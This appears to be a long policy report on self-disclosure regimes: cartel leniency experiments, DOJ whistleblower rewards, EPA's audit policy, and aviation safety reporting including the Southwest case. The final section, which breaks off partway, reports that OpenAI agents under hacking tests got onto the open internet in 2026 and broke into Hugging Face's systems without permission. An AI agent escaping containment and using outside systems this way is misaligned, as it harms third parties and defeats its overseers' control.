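Pairs spent less than half as much time in a cartel under leniency as under fines alone. After a conviction, pairs immediately formed a new cartel close to 40% of the time under fines alone but rarely under leniency, perhaps because being reported by a partner destroys more trust than being caught by an inspector.

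With leniency, fewer cartels formed, but they charged more, so the average price was about the same as with no antitrust law. Those cartels may have been more stable because subjects had learned that betraying a cartel led to a long price war.

In an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, fines without leniency raised the average price. Subjects who had been cheated reported their own cartel in 29% of cases where they could, even though they had to pay the fine too. The threat of being reported discouraged cheating. When the researchers removed the option to report in a session in Rome, the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6. A law that lets cartel members report each other but gives them no leniency could therefore help them keep their agreements.

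Rewards for reporting brought the average price closest to the competitive level. Pairs formed 120 cartels and reported 118 of them in the first round. No pair took turns collecting each other's fines, although in theory two subjects could have done so without either losing anything overall. Subjects mostly formed cartels to trick their partners, which helps to explain why cartels were no less common than with leniency alone.

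Another test in the same study denied leniency to the ringleader, as US policy does. This did not reduce deterrence, but prices rose. The researchers treat the result as preliminary, partly because they used two-member cartels, which were unfavorable to the rule because excluding one member leaves the other with nobody to race against.

### Fear of a partner without any risk of detection

Spagnolo was on the team that tested his theory. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) used the same game with 256 students in Rome and varied the size of the fine and the chance of detection. Four of the eight versions reused data from the earlier experiment.

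In the most revealing version of the experiment, the government never detected cartels, so the fine of 1,000 points applied only if someone reported. Leniency cut attempts to form a cartel by nearly 50 percentage points compared with no antitrust law. The same fine without leniency cut them by about half as much, although anyone who reported would have paid the full fine. The theory predicted no effect in that case, and the researchers suggest that the instructions, which described cartels as illegal, may have put some subjects off. The further reduction of 26 percentage points with leniency is better evidence of distrust.

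Raising the chance of detection from zero to 2% cut attempts by a further 16 percentage points without leniency, but made no significant difference with it. Cutting the fine from 1,000 to 200 points while raising detection from 2% to 10% left the expected fine unchanged, but attempts rose by 9 percentage points even with leniency. An enforcer with a leniency program may therefore gain more from heavy fines than from more inspections.

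Some economists have warned that too many leniency applications could leave authorities too busy to investigate cartels themselves, which would lower the chance of detection and perhaps encourage more cartels. Bigoni and colleagues cautiously suggest, based on their experiment, that this matters less if fines are high. But real cartel members can do more to build trust than the students in the experiment, who could only exchange suggested prices for 30 seconds.

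Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, note that the effects of leniency are less clear-cut in experiments that allow unrestricted communication. In one of them, leniency only delayed cartels. Subjects who could talk freely built trust, settled disputes, and rarely cheated or reported each other. Members of real cartels can meet for years, so experiments that restrict communication probably overstate how easily leniency breaks cartels up.

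### Fewer companies are applying

Leniency programs have spread to 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in the OECD's database on competition enforcement, but applications have fallen. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reported a 58% drop in OECD member jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021.

Applications have since partly recovered. They fell by 46% in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most raids, then rose by 12%, 23% and 58% in the next three years. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. They fell by 20% in 2024. Based on these yearly changes, applications were at about 68% of their 2015 level in 2019, 36% in 2020, 79% in 2023 and 63% in 2024. The yearly figures leave out the United States, where applications had also fallen before the 2022 revision.

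The 2020 collapse in leniency applications fits the theory well, since companies had less to fear from raids. But applications had already fallen by about a third before the pandemic, and Competition Policy International (2019) was publishing articles on a perceived decline by January 2019.

Confessions may decline because there are fewer cartels left to report. Programs may uncover a backlog of old cartels at first and find fewer as it shrinks, as in the successful cases in the table of discoveries. Heavy fines in the mid-2010s, including €2.93 billion for European truck makers, may also have discouraged new cartels. Alternatively, authorities may have relied on confessions and neglected their own investigations, which would lower the risk of staying silent. The number of cartel investigations also fell by around a third over the decade, but that is consistent with either explanation, because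 fewer confessions lead to fewer investigations.

The OECD lists other possible causes. Cooperating with authorities may have become more expensive as cartels grew more complex, and the threat of prison may have made cartel members more careful to prevent defections. Counting applications cannot test any of these explanations, because nobody knows how many cartels there are.

### Customers who sue after a confession

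A company that receives immunity from the government's fine can still be sued by its customers. In the airline cargo cartel, Lufthansa reported first and received full immunity, but Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion in damages, according to Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues. Such damages are part of C in the reporting condition.

American law makes this problem worse by letting victims claim three times their losses. Each cartel member can also be liable for the whole cartel's overcharges, not just its own. In 2004 Congress limited what companies that receive leniency must pay to the actual losses on their own sales, provided they cooperate satisfactorily with the victims who sue them.

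Suppose a firm's own sales caused $20 million of losses, and it would normally owe $60 million in damages. The fine is still $100 million and the government's chance of detecting the cartel is 5%. Without the 2004 law, reporting costs $60 million, while a silent firm that is exposed pays $160 million. Reporting is cheaper on average than staying silent only if the chance of betrayal is above 34%. With the law, reporting costs $20 million and the threshold falls to 8%. The law widens the gap between what the reporting firm and its partners owe by reducing only the reporting firm's damages.

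This protection depends on a court finding that the company cooperated satisfactorily, often long after it confessed. A company therefore can't count on the lower figure when it decides whether to report.

In Europe, victims can generally recover only their actual losses, but lawsuits have become more common. A 2014 EU directive made them easier to bring, while limiting the liability of a company with immunity mainly to its own customers and suppliers. In a laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, private claims led to fewer cartels, but those that formed were more stable. Protecting the whistleblower from these claims removed the added stability.

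Private damages claims cannot easily explain the whole decline in leniency applications. A column in Competition Policy International (2022) reports that applications fell faster in several jurisdictions that had recently introduced private lawsuits. But they also fell steeply in the United States, where victims have long been able to sue. The American decline would need another cause, or a rise in the size of the claims.

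### Paying employees to report cartels

The Justice Department has now added individual whistleblowers to the race to report first. On 8 July 2025, its Antitrust Division and the US Postal Service launched a program that pays people who report antitrust crimes, according to Weil's *A Million Reasons to Report* (2026). Polsinelli's *DOJ Pays First $1 Million Award Under New Antitrust Whistleblower Program* puts the awards at 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The crime must have some connection with the Postal Service, but the law firm alert *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) notes that routine mailings related to the scheme can be enough.

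The Justice Department's Antitrust Division made its first whistleblower award on 29 January 2026, giving $1 million for information that led to charges against EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used vehicles. EBLOCK agreed to a $3.28 million fine and a deferred prosecution agreement to settle allegations that it had failed to stop bid-rigging and fake bids, according to National Law Review's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026). Sidley's *Million-Dollar U.S. DOJ Antitrust Reward Underlines Broader and Growing Commitment* (2026) calculates the award at about 30% of the fine, the top of the range.

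Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) quotes Omed Assefi, an official at the Antitrust Division, as describing a "frenzy" of new reports. One award and an official's description of his own program do not show whether the program is exposing cartels that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

In theory, rewards for employees who report wrongdoing should make companies more willing to apply for leniency. Suppose a firm expects to pay $20 million in damages if it reports, and $160 million in fines and damages if it stays silent and is exposed. If it sees a 5% chance that the government will detect it and a 5% chance that its partner will report it, its chance of exposure is 9.75%. Silence then costs $15.6 million on average, so the firm keeps quiet. Adding a 10% chance that an employee will report raises the chance of exposure to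 18.8% and the average cost of silence to $30 million, so the firm should report. The threat of an employee reporting also applies to a company that broke the law without partners, and potentially to an AI developer with no rival that could expose it.

An employee's report also disqualifies the company from Type A leniency. Even if the company still qualifies for Type B, its managers can no longer count on protection from prosecution.

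## The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy: who discloses, and what

A factory that breaks an environmental rule rarely has a partner who might confess first, and it may not know that it has broken the rule. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas plants, which produced at least 4 million measurements (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*). Inspectors can't do that work for every plant, so regulators depend on companies to audit themselves.

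In several well-known cases, including one involving the brewer Coors in Colorado, companies told regulators that practices they had thought harmless were producing illegal emissions, and then received large fines. Companies demanded protection, and several states passed laws to provide it. In December 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, responded with its own audit policy. It revised the policy in 2000, and the revised terms still apply.

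### What the policy offers

A civil environmental penalty usually has two parts. The economic benefit is what the company gained by not complying, for example by putting off buying pollution controls. The gravity component is the punishment on top of that. Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company that meets nine conditions pays no gravity component:

1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, meaning documented, organized efforts to prevent, detect and correct violations.
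2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law set a shorter deadline.
4. It acted before a regulator started an inspection or investigation, an outsider complained or threatened to sue, or an employee informed the government.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days and repaired any harm.
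6. It agreed in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had no closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
8. The violation did not cause serious harm, create a possible imminent and substantial danger, or breach an order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets 75% off the gravity component. Suppose a violation saved a company $100,000 and the gravity component is $400,000. The company pays $100,000 if it found the violation through an audit, $200,000 if an employee found it by chance, and $500,000 if EPA found it. EPA keeps the right to collect the economic benefit so that violators can't undercut competitors who obey the law, but it may waive a trivial amount.

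The 21 days start when any employee or agent of the facility has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. A company that is unsure should report anyway and let EPA decide. The 21-day limit is much shorter than the Justice Department's 120-day limit, although EPA can agree in advance to a longer period for an audit of several sites.

EPA also defines "voluntary" differently from the Justice Department. Under EPA's policy, a company that finds a violation voluntarily can earn the full waiver even if the law then required it to report. The Justice Department would generally deny credit in that case. An AI developer with a legal duty to report incidents would be better off under a rule like EPA's if it found the problem through its own voluntary tests.

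For criminal violations, EPA will not recommend prosecuting a company that meets conditions 2 to 9, acts in good faith and adopts a systematic approach to prevention. It makes an exception if senior managers knowingly took part in the violation or deliberately ignored it, and it can still recommend charges against individuals. The Justice Department makes the final decision on whether to prosecute. The policy is only guidance. Some companies asked EPA to make it a binding regulation, but the agency preferred a text it could easily amend.

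### State laws that keep audits secret

EPA has promised since 1986 not to request audit reports routinely to start investigations, though it can demand them if it has other evidence of a violation. Many states went further. In 1993, Oregon passed the first audit privilege, which keeps audit documents out of court. By August 2001, according to a list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 25 states had a privilege. Twenty of them also gave companies some immunity, and Rhode Island gave immunity without a privilege.

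EPA opposes both kinds of law. It argues that a privilege hides evidence of even the most serious violations from investigators and people who were harmed, and it has threatened to take back authority over federal programs from states whose laws go too far. As of 2000, federal courts had unanimously refused to recognize an audit privilege in government investigations, so a state privilege gave companies little protection from federal enforcers.

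### Quick answers for paperwork violations

By 2015 companies were sending in so many disclosures that EPA was struggling to resolve them promptly. EPA's *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015) kept the policy's nine conditions but moved nearly all civil disclosures to a website that sorts them into two categories.

Category 1 covers most violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they keep or use to the authorities. If the company certifies that it met all nine conditions, the website automatically issues a notice closing the matter with no penalty, and EPA spot-checks some of these cases. Failures to report a chemical release don't qualify, and neither do violations that saved the company a significant amount of money.

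All other disclosures fall into Category 2, and the company receives only an acknowledgment letter. EPA screens these reports for crimes and imminent hazards, but it decides whether to reduce the penalty only if it later considers enforcement. Companies with the least to lose, such as one that admits to a missing chemical inventory, therefore get a definite answer, while a company that admits to illegal emissions may wait indefinitely.

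The website has increased disclosure. According to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), companies were making about 545 disclosures a year through it, and disclosures had risen 75% since the launch. More than half of the disclosures concerned the emergency planning law.

In mid-2026 EPA's website still listed the same nine conditions. The larger recent change is in enforcement. D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, describe an agency that prefers cooperation to penalties and has reversed the previous administration's criminal enforcement initiatives.

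### What companies disclosed and what inspectors found

EPA announced in 2000 that about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and called use of the policy widespread. Pfaff and Sanchirico looked at what the companies had disclosed. One EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities, but 511 of those violations were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The other 89 were missing plans for diesel spills.

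To see whether GTE was typical, they collected EPA's files on 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations. They compared these with about 21,300 violations that EPA pursued through ordinary enforcement in the same years, either administratively or in court. They used the penalty EPA proposed before any discount for disclosure as a rough measure of seriousness.

| | Disclosed under the policy | EPA's administrative cases | Court cases |
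|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Violations of the emergency planning law | 72.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Violations of the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| Average proposed penalty per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

Disclosed violations also drew lower penalties than administrative cases under the same law, except under the Clean Air Act, where only four disclosures had a recorded penalty.

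Three very large cases supplied 44% of the disclosed violations, so they strongly affected the percentages. But even with only one violation counted per case, more than 70% still concerned reporting. Serious disclosures were also few in absolute number. Companies disclosed only about 290 violations that were not about paperwork, while ordinary enforcement dealt with nearly 14,000.

This comparison shows that companies disclosed different violations from the ones the EPA pursued, but not how many serious violations companies knew about and hid, because neither set of files includes violations that stayed secret.

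### Why the small violations come in

If the policy were simply a bad deal, companies would disclose few violations of any kind. Pfaff and Sanchirico think the explanation may lie in which part of the penalty EPA waives. Let x be the share of the full penalty F that is gravity. A company that qualifies for the full waiver pays (1 − x)F, while a silent one expects to pay pF. Leaving out publicity costs, it reports when

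p > 1 − x

F cancels out, so a heavier penalty doesn't make reporting more attractive if the gravity share stays the same. Failing to file a form saves a company very little, so nearly all of the penalty is the gravity component, but running a plant without proper pollution controls can save a lot of money, and EPA can recover all of it. The table applies the formula to GTE's batteries and to two hypothetical violations. In GTE's case, the economic benefit was $52,264 and the gravity component was $2.38 million.

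| Violation | Gravity share | Reporting pays if p is above (found by audit) | Reporting pays if p is above (found by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE's unreported batteries | 98% | 2% | 27% |
| Half punishment, half saved costs | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Mostly saved costs | 20% | 80% | 85% |

The batteries were worth reporting even if EPA had almost no chance of discovering them. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the economic benefit in only seven other disclosure cases, and in five the benefit was 2% or less of the penalty. That fits their explanation, but seven cases are too few to confirm it.

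Lawsuits have the same effect. Many environmental laws let private citizens sue violators, and a company that discloses illegal emissions is more exposed to such claims than one that corrects a missing report. Suppose the emissions carry a $1 million penalty, half of it economic benefit, and would also lead to $1 million in damages once they became known. The damages raise the detection probability needed to justify reporting from 50% to 75%.

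The conditions also filter out serious violations. Large polluters often find excess emissions through monitors that their permits require, and the second condition denies credit for anything found that way. EHS Daily Advisor quotes EPA as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and that the agency denied relief under the exclusion for serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. But companies with violations that serious may not have applied.

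Some companies probably fix serious problems and tell nobody. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that this might count as a success for the regulator, since the pollution stops. They suggest cutting the fine whenever a company's own audit helped EPA detect a violation, whether or not the company disclosed it, much like the adjustment Arlen and Kraakman described.

### Inspections bring disclosures

In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which EPA cites, more than 90% of companies that ran environmental audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. More than half said they would audit more in return for lower penalties.

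Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the effect of enforcement on disclosure under the audit policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently experienced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Similarly, Sarah Stafford found in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) that, for hazardous waste, facilities that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose than those that faced little chance of an inspection. Inspectors may visit the facilities most likely to have violations, which would also have more to disclose, so these studies don't fully isolate the effect of inspections.

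D'Angelo and Green argue the opposite, that companies were more willing to examine themselves and disclose under earlier administrations that enforced less aggressively, because they had less to fear from EPA's response. They give no figures. The 75% rise in disclosures up to 2018 is consistent with their view, but the new website also made disclosing easier in those years. Under the reporting condition, weaker enforcement should reduce disclosures. Both sides could be right if gentler treatment brings in minor violations and a greater risk of detection brings in serious ones. D'Angelo and Green, who advise companies on audits, also tell them to "be strategic about which potential noncompliance issues to disclose" and which to simply correct.

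According to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short and Toffel later found that regulators' scrutiny does more than threats of punishment to make companies keep their commitments to police themselves.

### Whether a small disclosure means anything

Defenders of the policy can reply that a missing form matters less than what the search for it shows about the company. A business that checks hundreds of sites for unfiled notices may be checking its smokestacks too. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) treats disclosure as a signal, which is informative only if a badly run company would find it too burdensome to fake. Admitting a violation to EPA is more burdensome than signing a code of conduct, so it should be more informative to regulators.

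They tested this on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. On average, those that disclosed and committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators reduced their scrutiny of them. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean compliance records, but there was no evidence of either among those with worse records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that regulators had used disclosures to identify companies that were policing themselves effectively. They also found that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that the companies deserved the lighter treatment. But companies chose whether to disclose, so some of the improvement might have happened without the policy.

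Lighter scrutiny also gives companies a reason to disclose minor violations in order to hide serious ones. Suppose a factory has 40 unfiled forms and a broken filter that would cost it $2 million in penalties if inspectors found it. If admitting to the forms cuts the chance of an inspection from 20% to 10%, the expected penalty for the filter falls by $200,000. Pfaff and Sanchirico call this a "red herring". Stafford's results make it harder to dismiss, because disclosers in her hazardous waste data later faced a lower chance of inspection, and the benefit was larger for facilities with poor records. Toffel and Short's 2008 results suggest that facilities with poor records benefited less, perhaps because the two studies covered different laws and inspectors.

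Kaplow and Shavell proposed that enforcers keep examining people who confess to a lesser offense, though less often. Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed a test of whether EPA needs to do the same. EPA would credibly announce, in a few selected areas, that disclosing a violation does not affect a facility's chance of inspection. If disclosures of paperwork violations then fell in those areas, it would mean that some companies had been using them to keep inspectors away.

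## Aviation safety reporting: protection for honest mistakes

A company that discloses a violation to EPA tells the agency who broke the rule. American aviation has a reporting program that withholds that from the regulator. Pilots, mechanics and other aviation workers describe what went wrong to a separate agency, which removes their names before passing anything on.

The program grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn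 other airlines' pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them, so it asked NASA to collect and process the reports. NASA has run the resulting program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since April 1976.

### What happens to a report

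FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets the current terms, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the process:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two NASA analysts read the report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. These reports keep the reporter's name.
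3. If any other report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove any other identifying details, add selected reports to a public database, and destroy the originals.

The FAA has promised not to seek these reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them in enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

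### The waiver

The FAA can still learn of a violation in another way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft leave its assigned altitude. The pilot can then produce the returned strip. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
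3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of an aviation rule in any enforcement action in the previous five years.
4. The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A finding of violation stands even when the FAA waives the penalty, so a pilot who uses the waiver probably can't use it again for five years.

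Reporting under the corporate programs guarantees that the enforcer learns of the violation, but a report to NASA does not change the chance that the FAA finds out. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake, a suspension would cost her $20,000 in lost pay, and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out. Not reporting costs her $1,000 on average. If she reports, she has to fill in a form, and if the FAA finds out anyway, she gets a finding on her record but no suspension. She should report even if detection is very unlikely.

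In return, the FAA gives up using these reports to catch violators and lowers the expected penalty for carelessness. That loss is probably small, because fines deter deliberate violations more than they prevent mistakes.

The line between deliberate and inadvertent conduct isn't always clear. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply. A pilot who carelessly skips a check might be denied the waiver for the same reason. But she would be no worse off for having reported, because the FAA would not have seen her report.

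### How many reports, and what they have changed

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the program's early days. It received 106,087 in all of 2023 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total is over 2.3 million. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, while controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each.

NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to act on them, but some have led to quick fixes. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could overlook in bad weather. After another alert, the FAA agreed to correct one of two FAA charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

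NASA also credits the system with contributing to the 1981 rule that bans nonessential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and to the early development of collision warning systems. Many other people worked on both, so the effect of the reports is hard to determine. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

### Programs for airlines and their employees

Two other programs send information directly to the FAA. Airlines and other regulated companies can report their own violations through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP). Employees of participating companies can report through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP).

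| | ASRS | VDRP | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, but mostly pilots | The company | Individual employees |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The company's FAA inspector | A committee of company, FAA and usually union officials |
| What the reporter avoids | A fine or suspension | A civil penalty | FAA penalties and discipline by the employer |
| Main exclusions | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents | Reckless or intentional acts | Intentional disregard for safety |

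The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) requires a company to notify the agency within 24 hours of detecting a violation and before the agency learns of it by other means. The company must stop the violation immediately and agree to a "comprehensive fix", meaning steps to keep it from happening again and a follow-up audit of whether they worked. The violation must not raise reasonable doubts about whether the company is qualified to operate.

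If the FAA accepts the report, it takes no action against the company and protects the report from public release. Unlike EPA, it does not collect what the company saved by breaking the rule. Both R and C in the reporting condition are therefore close to zero, and the main burden of reporting is having to stop the violation and fix its cause.

If the FAA rejects a company's report, it can use everything in it as evidence. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* criticizes an earlier version of the program from the reporter's side, because the FAA could take a company's confession and then refuse leniency by questioning the company's qualifications. A pilot who reports to NASA does not take that risk.

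### Southwest Airlines, 2007–2008

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. One person died and many were injured. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. Southwest Airlines did not have an adequate system for tracking these inspections, and 46 of its aircraft missed them. Those aircraft made more than 60,000 flights over up to nine months, carrying an estimated 6 million passengers.

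The fullest account is *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008), the Transportation Department inspector general's testimony to Congress. Southwest discovered the problem on 14 March 2007 and told its principal maintenance inspector at the FAA the next day. FAA rules required both the airline and the inspector to make sure the aircraft stopped flying immediately. The inspector instead encouraged Southwest to file a voluntary disclosure, which would spare it any penalty.

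Southwest filed the disclosure on 19 March, stating that it had stopped the violation, but it kept flying the aircraft until 23 March with the inspector's verbal permission. The aircraft made 1,451 flights after the first notification, and several landed at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. On 22 March another FAA inspector saw a mechanic in Chicago repairing a crack in one of the aircraft, which had flown the day before. By the end of the inspections, Southwest had found cracks in five of the aircraft.

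Southwest's comprehensive fix was to remind staff to review safety orders properly and to add one employee to the group that tracked them. The principal inspector accepted this and closed the case within weeks. The FAA could not check whether Southwest had reported all the aircraft until it obtained their tail numbers in November.

Two FAA inspectors reported what had happened. In April 2007, an FAA review team concluded that Southwest had flown aircraft it knew to be unairworthy and that the principal inspector had condoned it. The FAA moved him to another office but did not otherwise discipline him. He later admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft but had feared "negative consequences for the FAA". One of the two whistleblowers lost his oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint that investigators never substantiated. His office manager said the principal inspector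 had indicated that the complaint came from a Southwest representative.

The FAA started enforcement proceedings against Southwest only in November 2007. In February 2008 a House committee asked the inspector general to investigate, and on 6 March the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008), this would have been the largest fine ever against an airline. Southwest at first called the inspections "routine and redundant". Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* reported that at the House hearing in April, the airline's chairman and chief executive conceded that it should have used better judgment.

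Southwest settled for $7.5 million in March 2009. AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million* notes that the amount would double if the airline failed to make agreed safety improvements. The payment, which also covered another violation, came to about $125 for each flight without the required inspection.

If Southwest had grounded the aircraft on 15 March 2007, it might have paid no penalty for nine months of missed inspections. The main cost of using the program was taking 46 aircraft out of service, and the inspector let the airline avoid it.

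### Disclosure as a shield

Between December 2006 and March 2008, Southwest violated four FAA safety orders eight times in all and disclosed each violation. Five of the eight violations came after the FAA accepted the fix for the missed crack inspections, and some involved the same inspections. Scovel warned that disclosure programs could become "an easy amnesty path" for airlines that keep breaking the rules.

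The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) traced the failure to weak controls. One inspector could accept a disclosure and close it without a manager's review. Another inspector, who had reported to him, joined Southwest two weeks after leaving the FAA and ran the airline's disclosure program. The FAA also defined its customers as the companies it regulated, leaving out passengers.

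James Oberstar, who chaired the House committee, accused the FAA of complicity and of a "cozy relationship" with airlines, according to AIN (2008). In 2012 Congress required the FAA to confirm that neither a company nor an inspector had already reported a violation with the same root causes. A later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight*, found that the FAA had become better at checking the program's conditions but still often didn't know why the violations had happened.

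The FAA admitted serious lapses by some individuals in its Southwest offices but called the program extremely valuable. It agreed to require managers to approve disclosures and to bar former inspectors, for two years, from representing airlines they had overseen. It declined to rotate supervisory inspectors regularly, partly because it estimated that rotating principal inspectors alone would cost $12 million a year. Scovel also supported the idea of voluntary disclosure and did not want the FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines, but he objected to leniency without enough oversight.

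Later events make it harder to blame only a few individuals. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Department of Transportation Again Substantiates Failure of FAA Officials* (2010), the principal inspector's replacement also improperly accepted a Southwest disclosure, this time involving 55 aircraft. In February 2018, Southwest disclosed that it was giving pilots inaccurate weight and balance figures for its aircraft. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) found that the FAA had accepted repeated reports of this problem even though the errors continued for more than two years. The FAA proposed a $3.92 million fine in January 2020, and the inspector general published a critical audit the next month. From September 2020, the error rate stayed below 0.5%. Southwest paid $200,000 of the fine, and the FAA deferred the rest because of the improvements.

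The same investigation found that company and union members of Southwest's ASAP review committee pressed the FAA's representatives to accept reports that did not qualify, and sometimes delayed difficult cases until a more lenient representative was available. The committee accepted a report from a crew that had struck a wingtip while trying to land in severe wind and then landed elsewhere with little fuel. At another airline, ASAP accepted a report from pilots about an accident that killed a mechanic, even though the safety board would investigate the accident anyway.

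NASA's analysts face less of this pressure because they don't decide whether anyone receives a penalty. An airline or union has nothing to gain by persuading them to accept a report.

### What makes reporting cheap, and what the reports leave out

ASRS reduces the risk to reporters mainly by having NASA hold the reports instead of the FAA and by removing names. The FAA still funds the system, so NASA is not fully independent of the regulator. Anonymity also depends on having many possible reporters. A report about a confusing runway sign could come from thousands of pilots, but a report about an unusual AI product might identify its developer, which is a problem for proposals to copy ASRS for AI.

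The waiver excludes deliberate acts, so people who choose to break the rules get no leniency for coming forward. ASRS is therefore a better source on confusing charts and tired crews than on airlines that knowingly fly uninspected aircraft. In the Southwest case, the information that led to enforcement came from FAA inspectors.

Even for honest mistakes, the reports are not a representative sample. NASA cautions that some groups know more about the system or are more willing to use it, and that nobody can fully measure the resulting bias. If 100 close calls between aircraft happened in each of two regions, and pilots reported 60% in one and 20% in the other, the first region would appear three times as dangerous. The waiver may add another bias, because pilots have the most reason to report mistakes that the FAA could also discover.

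Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports to NASA fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Monthly ASAP reports from charter operators in the Air Charter Safety Foundation's program fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that better weather and safer flying may explain the fall, but so might a drop in willingness to report.

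Researchers can't compare American pilots with and without ASRS, because it has been open to all of them since 1976. Britain, Canada and Brazil introduced similar systems in 1982, 1985 and 1997, so researchers might be able to compare countries, as economists did for antitrust leniency laws. But fatal airline accidents are so rare that even a large benefit could be hard to detect.

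## How AI developers disclosed their own incidents in 2026

In 2026 AI developers had no equivalent of NASA to take confidential reports, and no government offered them leniency for admitting a safety incident. Several disclosed incidents anyway between July and November. Most of these incidents involved agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. During training or testing, the agents got onto the open internet and used other organizations' computer systems without permission.

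### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had told law enforcement but did not then know who was responsible. Agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills.

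OpenAI did not know this either. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave.

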